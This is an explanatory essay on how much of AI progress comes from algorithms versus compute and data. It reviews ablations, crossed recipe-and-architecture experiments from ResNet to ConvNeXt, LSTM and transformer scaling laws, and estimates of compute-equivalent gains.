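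The two men also count different things. Byrnes divides progress into five categories:

- changes to the core learning algorithm
- methods that make long contexts affordable
- optimizations for particular hardware
- better data
- changes that don't amount to a saving in training compute, such as learning from human feedback or reasoning at length before answering

His factor of 10 covers only the first category, while Amodei's description also includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. Byrnes suspects that including these leads to double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. When it buys more chips, the extra communication between them reduces the figure to 40%, until its engineers get it back to 60%. They have improved efficiency by a factor of 1.5, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% has already included that. Figures that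 one commenter collected are consistent with this. Megatron-LM used 30% of capacity in 2019, PaLM 46% in 2022 and Llama 3.1 about 40% in 2024.

Byrnes checks his estimate against nanochat, a project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. By Karpathy's figures, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, optimizations 2.5 and better data 8. The hardware factor comes from a published trend, but the others are guesses he chose to make the total come out right, so the breakdown shows only that his account is possible.

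His total is more informative than his breakdown of it. Apart from cheaper hardware, all other progress combined accounts for a factor of about 100, far below 3,000. But nanochat is a small model, so the comparison can't rule out larger gains that appear only at greater scale. It also can't rule out larger gains that companies have kept secret.

### Benefits that small experiments don't measure

Some useful changes look worthless or even harmful when researchers count only training operations. Attention normally runs several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own set of vectors describing the earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, the heads share one set. Sanderson and colleagues measured a gain of 0.67 for this change in their smaller model, meaning it made training less efficient. But in the original test of the method, which they also cite, the time to generate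 a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds because the model had far less to keep in memory. Byrnes counts it among the methods that made long contexts practical, though he doesn't know how to quantify their value.

Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, which are too short for such benefits to appear. They expect that even the gain from rotary encoding depends on sequence length. Compute-equivalent gain can also fail to reflect savings in time. FlashAttention cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 to 320 minutes, but its compute-equivalent gain was exactly 1.

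A gain may also grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for the post-2017 refinements as a group and found scaling exponents of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the retro one. At face value, that difference would multiply the gain by about 1.8 for every million-fold increase in compute. They consider the difference very small and infer that no individual refinement changes the exponent much. This is a reasonable inference, but opposite effects could cancel out within the group, and their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

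Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, report two changes that worked better at larger scale. Between their smaller and larger models, the gain from multi-query attention rose from 0.67 to 0.93, and the gain from sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, rose from 0.52 to 0.96. The gains reported for the larger model conflict with the losses in the same table. With either change, the larger model ended with a lower loss than the plain version, which by the paper's formula means a gain of at least 1. Correcting the gains would make the upward trend steeper, but the inconsistency makes the measurements harder to trust.

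The most important open case is mixture-of-experts, which replaces a feed-forward block with many parallel ones, called experts, and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without using more compute per token. Sanderson and colleagues argue that it helps mainly in very large runs, above 10^23 FLOP. They suggest that in small models, routing adds overhead and the experts have too little capacity to specialize, but they did not test this. But Narang and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts helped a model that used about as much compute per token as their 223-million-parameter baseline, so it doesn't need enormous scale to be useful.

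Estimates of the gain from using experts vary widely. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a factor of 7 to 11. The lower figure comes from a model with experts that trained about seven times faster than an ordinary model with the same compute per token. The higher figure comes from comparing the GPU hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, though Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that these models differ in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several other comparisons and estimated a gain of at most a factor of 2, which they treat as constant. One of the studies they cite found that models scaled similarly with and without experts, but its results were noisy.

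At the growth rate of compute used above, a constant twofold gain equals about six months of growth in compute budgets, and an elevenfold gain equals about 20 months. Newer training recipes increase the number of experts as compute grows, which Gundlach and colleagues say could make the gain depend on scale. They leave the scaling experiments that would test this to future work.

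## Giving old architectures new training recipes and new data

An ablation puts one old part back into a modern system, while the opposite experiment keeps the old architecture and updates the training recipe and data. Researchers need both because a new architecture is rarely the only change. Its inventors usually train it for longer than its predecessor, tune it more carefully, do more to prevent overfitting and sometimes use more data. They then compare its score with one that someone else published years earlier, and the architecture gets credit for the whole difference.

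In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) write a model's accuracy as f(A, T, N), where A is the architecture, T is the training recipe (everything about training other than the architecture), and N is noise, including the luck of picking the best of many runs. The best recipe depends on the architecture, so training two architectures the same way can still favor one of them, if researchers developed the recipe for it. The remedy is a crossed design, which trains each architecture with each recipe.

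Wightman and colleagues tried this with ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about as many parameters. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats them as tokens. They tuned one recipe for each network. Both recipes used the same batch size and 300 passes through the ImageNet training images. The table gives percent accuracy on the standard test images, with results on a second test set in brackets.

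| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 (67.9) | 79.2 (67.9) |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 (68.1) | 80.4 (69.2) |

On the standard images, each network scores higher than the other when both are trained with its own recipe, so an experimenter with only one recipe could have concluded that either network was better. The ResNet's win is doubtful, because 100 runs with different random seeds averaged 79.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. When each network has its best recipe, the transformer leads by 0.5 points on the standard images and by 1.3 on the second test set. That advantage looks real, but it is much smaller than the ResNet's gain from newer recipes.

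### Old image networks with new recipes

With the usual recipe of 90 passes over the training data, ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.1%. Wightman and colleagues raised this to 80.4% without changing the architecture. They distorted and blended the training images, skipped layers at random during training, and changed the optimizer and the loss function. They also trained for 600 passes, which takes almost seven times as much compute. Their least compute-intensive recipe, which makes 100 passes over smaller images, reached 78.1% with a little over half the compute of the usual recipe. Better training alone therefore gave a compute-equivalent gain of at least 1.8.

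Older networks benefited most. The 600-pass recipe raised ResNet-152's score from 78.3% to 82.0%, but EfficientNet-B4, a 2019 design that already had a modern recipe, fell from 82.9% to 81.6%. The smaller EfficientNet-B2 had led ResNet-50 by four points in the published results. With the 600-pass recipe, both scored 80.4%. EfficientNet-B2 needs only a quarter as many operations per image, but ResNet-50 ran faster on the graphics processor that Wightman and colleagues used, at about 2,540 images per second against 1,790.

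Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, reached similar conclusions with ResNet-200. Changing the training methods alone raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture brought it to 83.4%. The resulting family of networks was about as accurate as the EfficientNets and 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

Bello and colleagues credit training with three-quarters of the improvement, and their step-by-step results show how much the changes depended on one another. When they lengthened training from 90 to 350 passes, accuracy fell by 0.5 points because the network overfitted. Longer training helped only after they added measures against overfitting. Dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points until they weakened weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero. Weakening it raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Someone who had tested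 longer training or dropout alone would have rejected it.

### From a ResNet to a ConvNeXt

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, went on to change the architecture itself, but without adding attention. Starting from ResNet-50, they copied design choices one by one from the Swin Transformer, a vision transformer whose attention works within small windows of the image. They called the result ConvNeXt.

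| Change, added to all those above it | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original recipe | 76.1% |
| Training recipe of the vision transformers | 78.8% |
| Different division of layers among stages | 79.4% |
| Image cut into 4×4 patches at the input | 79.5% |
| Separate filter for each channel, and a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks that are widest in the middle | 80.6% |
| Filter moved to the start of the block | 79.9% |
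| Filters of 7×7 instead of 3×3 | 80.6% |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 80.6% |
| One activation function per block | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4% |
| Layer instead of batch normalization | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% |
| Swin Transformer of the same size | 81.3% |

The recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained, and the architecture for the other 3.2. This may overstate the architecture's share, because Wightman and colleagues got 79.8% from an unmodified ResNet-50 with the same number of passes through the training data. That is one point more than Liu and colleagues' model scored before they changed its design. However, ConvNeXt might also have done better with a recipe tuned for it.

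The table includes two of the landmark inventions, ReLU and normalization. Replacing ReLU made no difference, so at this stage it was one of several workable activation functions. Normalization was harder to do without. The network did well with fewer normalization layers, but when Liu and colleagues added separate layers to reduce resolution, training diverged until they put normalization next to them.

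ConvNeXt is good evidence that an image classifier of this size doesn't need attention. It is weaker evidence that researchers would have built such a network if the transformer had never existed. Every change had appeared in earlier work on convolutional networks, but nobody had combined them all until Liu and colleagues did so by imitating a transformer.

### Convolutions with billions of images

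Liu and colleagues found ConvNeXt level with the Swin Transformer or slightly ahead even after pre-training their networks on about 14 million images. The amount of data matters because defenders of the vision transformer could argue that its advantage appears only with large datasets. Smith, Brock and colleagues used about 4 billion images in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They complain that many papers had compared transformers with the original ResNet, and that the strongest transformers had received far more compute than any convolutional network.

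"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" describes training NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, without changing their design. Loss fell along a power law as compute grew, as it does for language models. The table compares the paper's largest network with published vision transformers, after each was fine-tuned on ImageNet. The transformers' training times are estimates.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Hours of pre-training on one TPU-v4 core |
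|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Smith and colleagues had optimized the NFNets for this chip. On the previous generation, their network would have needed about 250,000 hours (the paper prints 250, evidently a typo), while ViT-g/14 took 210,000 and SoViT-400m/14 took 230,000. The ranking therefore depends on the hardware, but the differences are small on both chips. Accuracy also changes little with compute at this level. ViT-G/14 took more than twice as long to train as ViT-g/14 and scored only a quarter of a point higher, so the test could easily miss a twofold compute-equivalent gain for either architecture.

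Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and has stable gradients. Residual connections and normalization help keep gradients stable, so this conclusion implies that attention is replaceable in image networks, but not that every invention is. Smith and colleagues also trained without Adam. They used SGD with momentum and batches of 4,096 images, and it worked even though SGD has trouble with large batches in language models.

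These comparisons date from 2021 to 2023 and mostly concern image classification. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that transformers may have practical advantages elsewhere, such as the ability to use similar components for images and text.

### Recurrent networks with better tuning

Language researchers had met the same problem earlier. By 2017, several new recurrent designs had beaten the LSTM on standard texts. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that the LSTM had lost because it had received less tuning. They compared it with the recurrent highway network and with NAS, a design chosen by automated search from thousands of candidates. A program tuned each model's learning rate, dropout and other settings. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) for models with 24 to 28 million parameters.

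| Architecture | Best earlier result, Penn Treebank | After tuning, Penn Treebank | After tuning, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. On a third dataset, a large extract of Wikipedia, it tied with the highway network. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favored the LSTM, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, which left less to gain. Tuning one four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials. Melis and colleagues treat perplexity differences as reliable only when they are about 1.0 or more.

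An LSTM of about the same size had scored 78.4 on Penn Treebank in 2014. Lowering that to 58.3 reduces the loss by almost 7%, more than the roughly 5% that Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Penn Treebank is so small that any protection against overfitting improves the score. Part of the improvement also came from changes to the model, such as using the same table of word vectors for input and output. Still, the comparison shows that measuring a new architecture against an untuned LSTM can make it look twice as good as it is.

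In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) compared transformers with RNMT+, their updated version of Google's recurrent translation system, GNMT, using the same software and data. They gave GNMT techniques introduced with rival architectures, including layer normalization, attention with several heads, and label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less certain of the correct word. They also changed the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, so that every layer read the sentence in both directions. The scores are in BLEU, where higher is better.

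| System | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 38.95 | 24.67 |
| Smaller transformer | 39.43 | 27.26 |
| Larger transformer | 40.73 | 27.94 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 |

RNMT+ and the larger transformer have almost the same number of parameters. RNMT+ needs about 10% fewer operations for a sentence of 50 tokens, and both were trained for about the same number of passes through the French data. So at this scale, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over RNMT+ was about 1. The original transformer paper's results imply a gain of at least 7, but that gain is relative to GNMT, which was a weak baseline.

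The recurrent system, RNMT+, did use more hardware. Each processor handled 30 sentence pairs per second with RNMT+ and 50 with the larger transformer. Chen and colleagues compensated by training RNMT+ on 32 processors and the transformer on 16. Both French systems finished in 120 hours, so RNMT+ used twice as many processor-hours for about the same number of operations.

RNMT+ also keeps attention between the two languages, residual connections, normalization, dropout and Adam. It therefore tests only whether a translation model can use recurrence where the transformer uses self-attention. When Chen and colleagues removed layer normalization, training became unstable in both systems. Replacing multi-head attention with a single head lowered RNMT+'s score by 0.6 points and the transformer's by 0.9.

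They also swapped parts between the two systems. A transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder, the part that writes the translation, scored 41.12 on French, and a recurrent encoder with a transformer decoder scored 39.92. Self-attention was better for reading a complete sentence, and recurrence was better for writing one word by word. Today's chatbots also produce text one token at a time, but their contexts are far longer than the single sentences RNMT+ was tested on.

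### A network from 1989

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy retrained a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes. The network had fewer than 10,000 parameters. Training originally took three days on a workstation, but only about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he made substitutes from a later collection. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, slightly fewer than the original network did.

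He then modernized the recipe in stages. A loss function suited to classification made the network fit its training images perfectly but did not improve its test performance. Switching to AdamW reduced the test mistakes to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel and training for longer reduced them to 43. Adding dropout and ReLU and training even longer reduced them to 32, though ReLU alone brought no substantial gain. Karpathy also tried more data. The table shows the number of mistakes for each combination of recipe and amount of data.

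| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 recipe | 82 | 54 |
| Modern recipe | 32 | 24 |

Training with the old recipe on more images used about 30 times the original training compute, while training with the new recipe on the original images used about 3.5 times the original compute and led to far fewer mistakes. Using more compute to train for longer with the original recipe and images hardly improved the results.

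A larger network might have made better use of the compute, and Karpathy expected further progress to require one. He thought residual connections and normalization matter only for much larger models. A similarly tiny vision transformer did worse than the 1989 design.

### Seven model recipes and seven text collections

In an experiment published in September 2026, Patel and Han applied the crossed design to language models. They chose seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2, and seven public text collections from the same years. The first collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers used a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

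They trained all 49 combinations with about 3 × 10^18 FLOP each, and some combinations at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19. At each budget they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. Every run used the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. The training texts differed, so they could not compare losses and instead used the average score on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

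The factors of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models compare the choices of 2025 with those of 2019 at the largest budget. The model recipes combine architecture with optimizer, initialization and learning-rate schedule, so architecture's share of the 3.7 is unknown.

Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent. A formula that adds one number for the model recipe and one for the text explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. The rest mixes real interactions with noise, which they can't separate because they trained each combination only once. Their compute figures suggest more overlap. If the gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7), but changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years.

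They list other reasons for caution. They tuned little besides the learning rate, so the uncertainty about the model recipes is larger than their error bars show. One newer recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, perhaps by chance. Small models may also benefit unusually from well-chosen text because their capacity is limited. A large model has more room for poorer text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that developers must repeat it many times. Some model improvements help only at larger scale or with longer contexts, and others make models cheaper to run rather than to train. All of this could make the model's share larger in the biggest systems.

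### What better data means

A year earlier, Beren Millidge had argued from his experience in the field that data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example compares two open models, Llama 2 and the much better Qwen3, whose architectures and training setups he considers practically identical. He admitted that he had no detailed measurements and proposed an experiment that would train models from 2022 and 2025 on data from each year. Patel and Han's small-scale results agree with his prediction.

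Millidge's explanation also limits what their factor of 12.0 means, because by better data he means data closer to the tasks that people measure. He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the 20th century. Qwen3's training data includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, a subject that nobody tests.

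One of Patel and Han's own results also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, scored much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han think the benchmarks don't test what a model learns from such texts. Different benchmarks could have given a different factor for data.

The choice of measure also explains why the data argument doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most of the estimated progress to algorithms. They measured loss on a fixed kind of text, and better training data affects that loss much less than it affects benchmark scores. In a discussion of Millidge's essay, one of Gundlach's coauthors denied that data must account for all the progress that the algorithms they studied don't explain.

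### Making compute usable

Patel and Han think model research mattered chiefly because it made large amounts of compute usable, but their experiment could not test this, since even its largest runs were tiny by current standards. The older experiments offer some support. Bello and colleagues' ResNet got worse with longer training until they added protection against overfitting, and Karpathy's extra training passes did not help until he altered the images. In both cases, the old method could not have caught up through longer training alone. Those limits came from small datasets, however, whereas Patel and Han are mainly concerned with instability, memory and speed. The closest parallel is Chen and colleagues' finding that neither the recurrent translator nor the transformer would train stably without layer normalization. They add that other adjustments and new tuning, which they did not try,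 might have made stable training possible.

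## How LSTMs and transformers improve as compute grows

Most of the experiments above compare architectures at a single scale or over a narrow range of scales. In 2018, Chen and colleagues found that a well-tuned recurrent translation model matched the transformer, but their result doesn't show whether it would still have done so with a thousand times more compute. That depends on whether the LSTM has a lower scaling exponent than the transformer.

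### Whether architecture changes the slope

Early evidence suggested that a better architecture lowers error but doesn't make it fall faster as training data grows. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) reached this conclusion in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, using about 50 years of GPU time. They trained LSTMs with two and four layers, and recurrent highway networks, on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word text collection, and searched for the best model size for each amount of data. The loss fell as a power of dataset size, with an exponent of about 0.066 for all three designs. The four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than the two-layer ones at every dataset size. Two speech recognizers, one with attention and one without, also shared an exponent.

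However, they tested no transformers, and all their language models were recurrent. Their exponents also measure how loss falls with data, and models with the same exponent for data can have different exponents for compute. The best size for a four-layer LSTM grew as the 0.78 power of the dataset, compared with 0.69 for a two-layer one. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of words, the loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.066/1.78, or 0.037, for the deeper network and 0.066/1.69, or 0.039, for the shallower one. This difference is small, but it would be larger for two architectures whose best sizes grow with data at more different rates.

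*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared the loss of LSTMs and transformers across a range of parameter counts, training both on the same web text with a context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later tokens because LSTMs make poor use of distant text. A test with short sequences will therefore understate the transformer's advantage.

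Parameter count is an imperfect measure of compute. Kaplan and colleagues also tried a recurrent transformer, which applies the same parameters several times. It did slightly better than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters, but it used more compute per parameter. Among standard transformers, shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

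The best early comparison in terms of compute is *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), a study of speech at Amazon. Droppo and Elibol trained LSTMs and transformers on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next few hundredths of a second of sound. Both had residual connections and layer normalization, so the comparison isolates recurrence and self-attention better than most. The reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. Halving it therefore took about 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times as much with a transformer.

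The LSTMs did better at small sizes, and both curves approached the same irreducible loss. According to these fits, the LSTM would keep improving with more compute and could in principle reach any loss that the transformer reaches. But its disadvantage would grow by a factor of about 1.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. Droppo and Elibol measured only how well the networks predicted sound, and left open how this would affect speech recognition.

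*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) tested ten architectures at up to five sizes. It included no LSTM, but its results show that comparing architectures at only one size can be misleading. The table gives the loss for seven of the ten. Models in the same column are similar in size but don't use exactly the same compute.

| Architecture | Tiny | Base | Large | XL |
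|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Transformer with gated linear units | 2.35 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Transformer with a mixture of softmaxes at the output | 2.37 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Universal Transformer, with shared parameters | 2.73 | 1.91 | 1.67 | – |
| Lightweight convolutions instead of self-attention | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
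| Performer, with a cheaper approximation of attention | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

At the smallest size, the convolutional model is almost level with the transformer. Between the two largest sizes, the convolutional model's compute nearly doubles but its loss hardly changes, while the transformer's loss falls from 1.61 to 1.49. The Evolved Transformer is slightly ahead of the transformer at the smallest size but behind it at the largest. When Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each architecture's results, the plain transformer generally had the steepest slope, even though other designs beat it at some sizes. Variants that kept full attention had similar slopes, while those that replaced it or reused parameters were harder to scale.

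This contradicts the idea that architecture only shifts the curve. But all the models were trained for the same number of steps, with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, in a setup built for transformers. An architecture that needs a different schedule at large sizes would appear to stop improving. Narang and colleagues had faced the same difficulty when they tested modifications under identical settings.

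### Scaling runs on web text

Gundlach and colleagues measured the exponents for LSTMs and transformers in language modelling. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, using the same web text and tokenizer. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, in sequences of 128 tokens. They used a plain single-layer LSTM, with most settings taken from Melis and colleagues' 2017 tuning study, and left out later redesigns such as xLSTM.

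Tuning clearly affected the results. The 2017 settings included dropout, which suits repeated training on a small dataset. Removing it lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues chose learning rates separately for each architecture by running short trials with eight candidates at each of 11 sizes and fitting a curve to the best values. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every size and had a lower exponent.

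They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted power laws to the lowest losses at each level of compute. "Retro" is their transformer with older components.

| Architecture | Coefficient | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The coefficient is the reducible loss the curve predicts at one FLOP, so it has no practical meaning on its own. Based on the exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the modern transformer and 31,000 times as much with the LSTM. The retro transformer's exponent is close to the modern one's, so most of the difference is between the LSTM and the retro transformer.

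These exponents can't be compared directly with those in other papers. Kaplan and colleagues reported a compute exponent of only 0.050 for transformers, but they used different text and fitted the whole loss without subtracting an irreducible part.

### The gain as a function of compute

With the LSTM as the old method and the modern transformer as the new one, the earlier formula for the compute-equivalent gain becomes, for an LSTM trained with compute C:

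f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

The gain almost doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be more efficient. But the fits probably use only points from 10^16 FLOP upward, so they are unreliable at such small scales. The same fits also give the extra compute that an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with compute C, which is very different from the gain at large scale.

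| Compute C, in FLOP | Saving if a transformer matches an LSTM trained with C | Extra compute for an LSTM to match a transformer trained with C |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7× | 15× |
| 10^17 | 14× | 37× |
| 10^19 | 49× | 220× |
| 10^22 | 340× | 3,200× |

At 10^22 FLOP, the fitted curves predict a loss of about 3.2 for the LSTM and 2.7 for the transformer. A transformer could reach 3.2 with about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, while an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 2.7. The right-hand column grows faster because the LSTM's curve is flatter, so closing the same gap in loss takes a larger multiple of compute.

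These numbers are sensitive to rounding in the published exponents, so the 340 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. If each exponent is off by up to half a unit in its last digit and the coefficients stay the same, the saving could be anywhere from 5 to 10 at 10^16 FLOP, and from about 200 to 560 at 10^22.

In these fits, LSTMs keep improving as compute grows, but to match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^1.39. If training compute for both grew at the same steady rate, LSTMs would take about 1.4 years to make the progress transformers make in one year. With growth of 4.1-fold a year, an LSTM would match a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP almost six years later, and the delay would keep getting longer. The transformer is therefore necessary in practice to reach its level of performance at any given date, though in principle an LSTM could reach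 the same level later with more compute. This estimate assumes that developers would have kept increasing training compute for a method that improved more slowly.

### How the gains add up to 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues used the fits to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They calculated that an LSTM would need about 3,360 times as much compute to match the methods of 2023 at the typical compute used for that year's notable models, a little over 10^22 FLOP.

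| Change | Factor | Share of the total, in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer with the 2020 balance of size and data | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 balance to the 2022 balance | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The 2.6 is roughly the product of their assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts and their measured 1.33-fold gain from other refinements. The 352 is close to the 340 in the earlier table only by coincidence. It measures the extra compute an LSTM would need compared with an older transformer that its developers had made too large for the amount of training text.

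That mistake came from the scaling laws of 2020. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to enlarge the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two should grow about equally, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Later researchers traced the earlier advice to the small size of the models, the exclusion of embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors), and a fixed warmup period for the learning rate.

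Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake without training any models. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for a transformer with N parameters and D training tokens:

L(N, D) = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

For each compute budget, they used the formula to calculate the loss at the parameter count (N) and token count (D) given by the 2020 rule, then found the smallest budget that reaches the same loss with the best N and D. At 10^23 FLOP, the 2020 rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the formula gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Choosing N and D with the formula achieves the 2020 rule's loss with about a seventh of the compute.

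By their formula, the gain from rebalancing falls from about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP to almost exactly 1 at 10^19, where the two rules agree, then rises to 3.4 at 10^22. From about 10^23, it grows roughly with the square root of compute. So a gain can depend on scale even when the architecture and its best achievable exponent stay the same.

The rebalancing changed how developers used the transformer, so the 352-fold figure understates the architecture's own advantage. With its compute well divided between parameters and training tokens, the 2017-style transformer is 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300, times as efficient as the LSTM. The LSTM's fit already assumes 40 tokens per parameter, so the 2020 rule doesn't reduce its efficiency.

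Gundlach and colleagues calculated a total of 6,930 in the first version of their paper, instead of 3,360, and the abstract they have listed for the 2026 ICML conference still gives 6,930. Between the two versions, they extended their LSTM runs from 11.2 million parameters to 20.5 million. Both totals are within a factor of 7 of Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000, but this is weak confirmation because the uncertainty in that estimate spans several orders of magnitude.

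### Why the rate of progress depends on the reference model

Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute. Its efficiency advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so that comparison shows no progress. Its advantage over an LSTM, however, grows as the 0.39 power of compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that advantage grows by about 73% a year, even though the laboratory has introduced no new methods. Gundlach and colleagues gave a rate of about 63% in the first version of their paper.

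Both measurements are correct. The LSTM falls further behind the transformer as scale increases, so keeping it would have meant a larger loss each year. Regressions such as Ho and colleagues' attribute steady gains to the passage of time, but some of those gains may come from using the transformer, invented in 2017, at ever larger scales. A developer who already had a transformer in 2023 could not have obtained those gains again by waiting for new ideas. For a tiny model, switching from the LSTM gave a gain of only about sevenfold, regardless of the year. A measured gain of thousands of times can therefore come mostly from one change of architecture.

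### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 budget is about five orders of magnitude larger. The LSTM's curve must be extrapolated even further, because an LSTM that needed 3,360 times that budget would use more than 10^25 FLOP, over eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. Epoch AI's newsletter calls the original version of this extrapolation heroic and notes that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales. If the final fits begin at 10^16 FLOP, as those in the first version did, the LSTM's exponent is estimated from only about one order of magnitude of compute. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and the first author told the newsletter's writer that the project had been short of compute.

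The published error bars on the exponents are at most 0.001, but they cover only the scatter of the points around the fitted line. Gundlach and colleagues also varied the difference between the exponents, 0.026, by 25% in each direction. When they held the LSTM's and transformer's measured performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that calculation also changes the losses within the range they had measured. Varying the assumed irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the total much less.

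The transformer's curve is more reliable than the LSTM's. Its exponent is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found with the same tokenizer and similar text. There is very little comparable work on large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and the experiments with SGD showed that better settings can greatly help a method that looks inferior. The transformer's estimated advantage is very sensitive to such tuning. If it lowered the LSTM's reducible loss by 10% at 10^22 FLOP, the 340-fold compute saving would shrink to about 110-fold.

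The LSTMs also had an unusually large share of their parameters in the embedding table. The largest had a single layer of 384 units and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the table held about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for recurrent processing. The model also used the table to score every possible next token, so that step took more than 90% of the multiplications. In the largest transformer, the table held less than half of the parameters.

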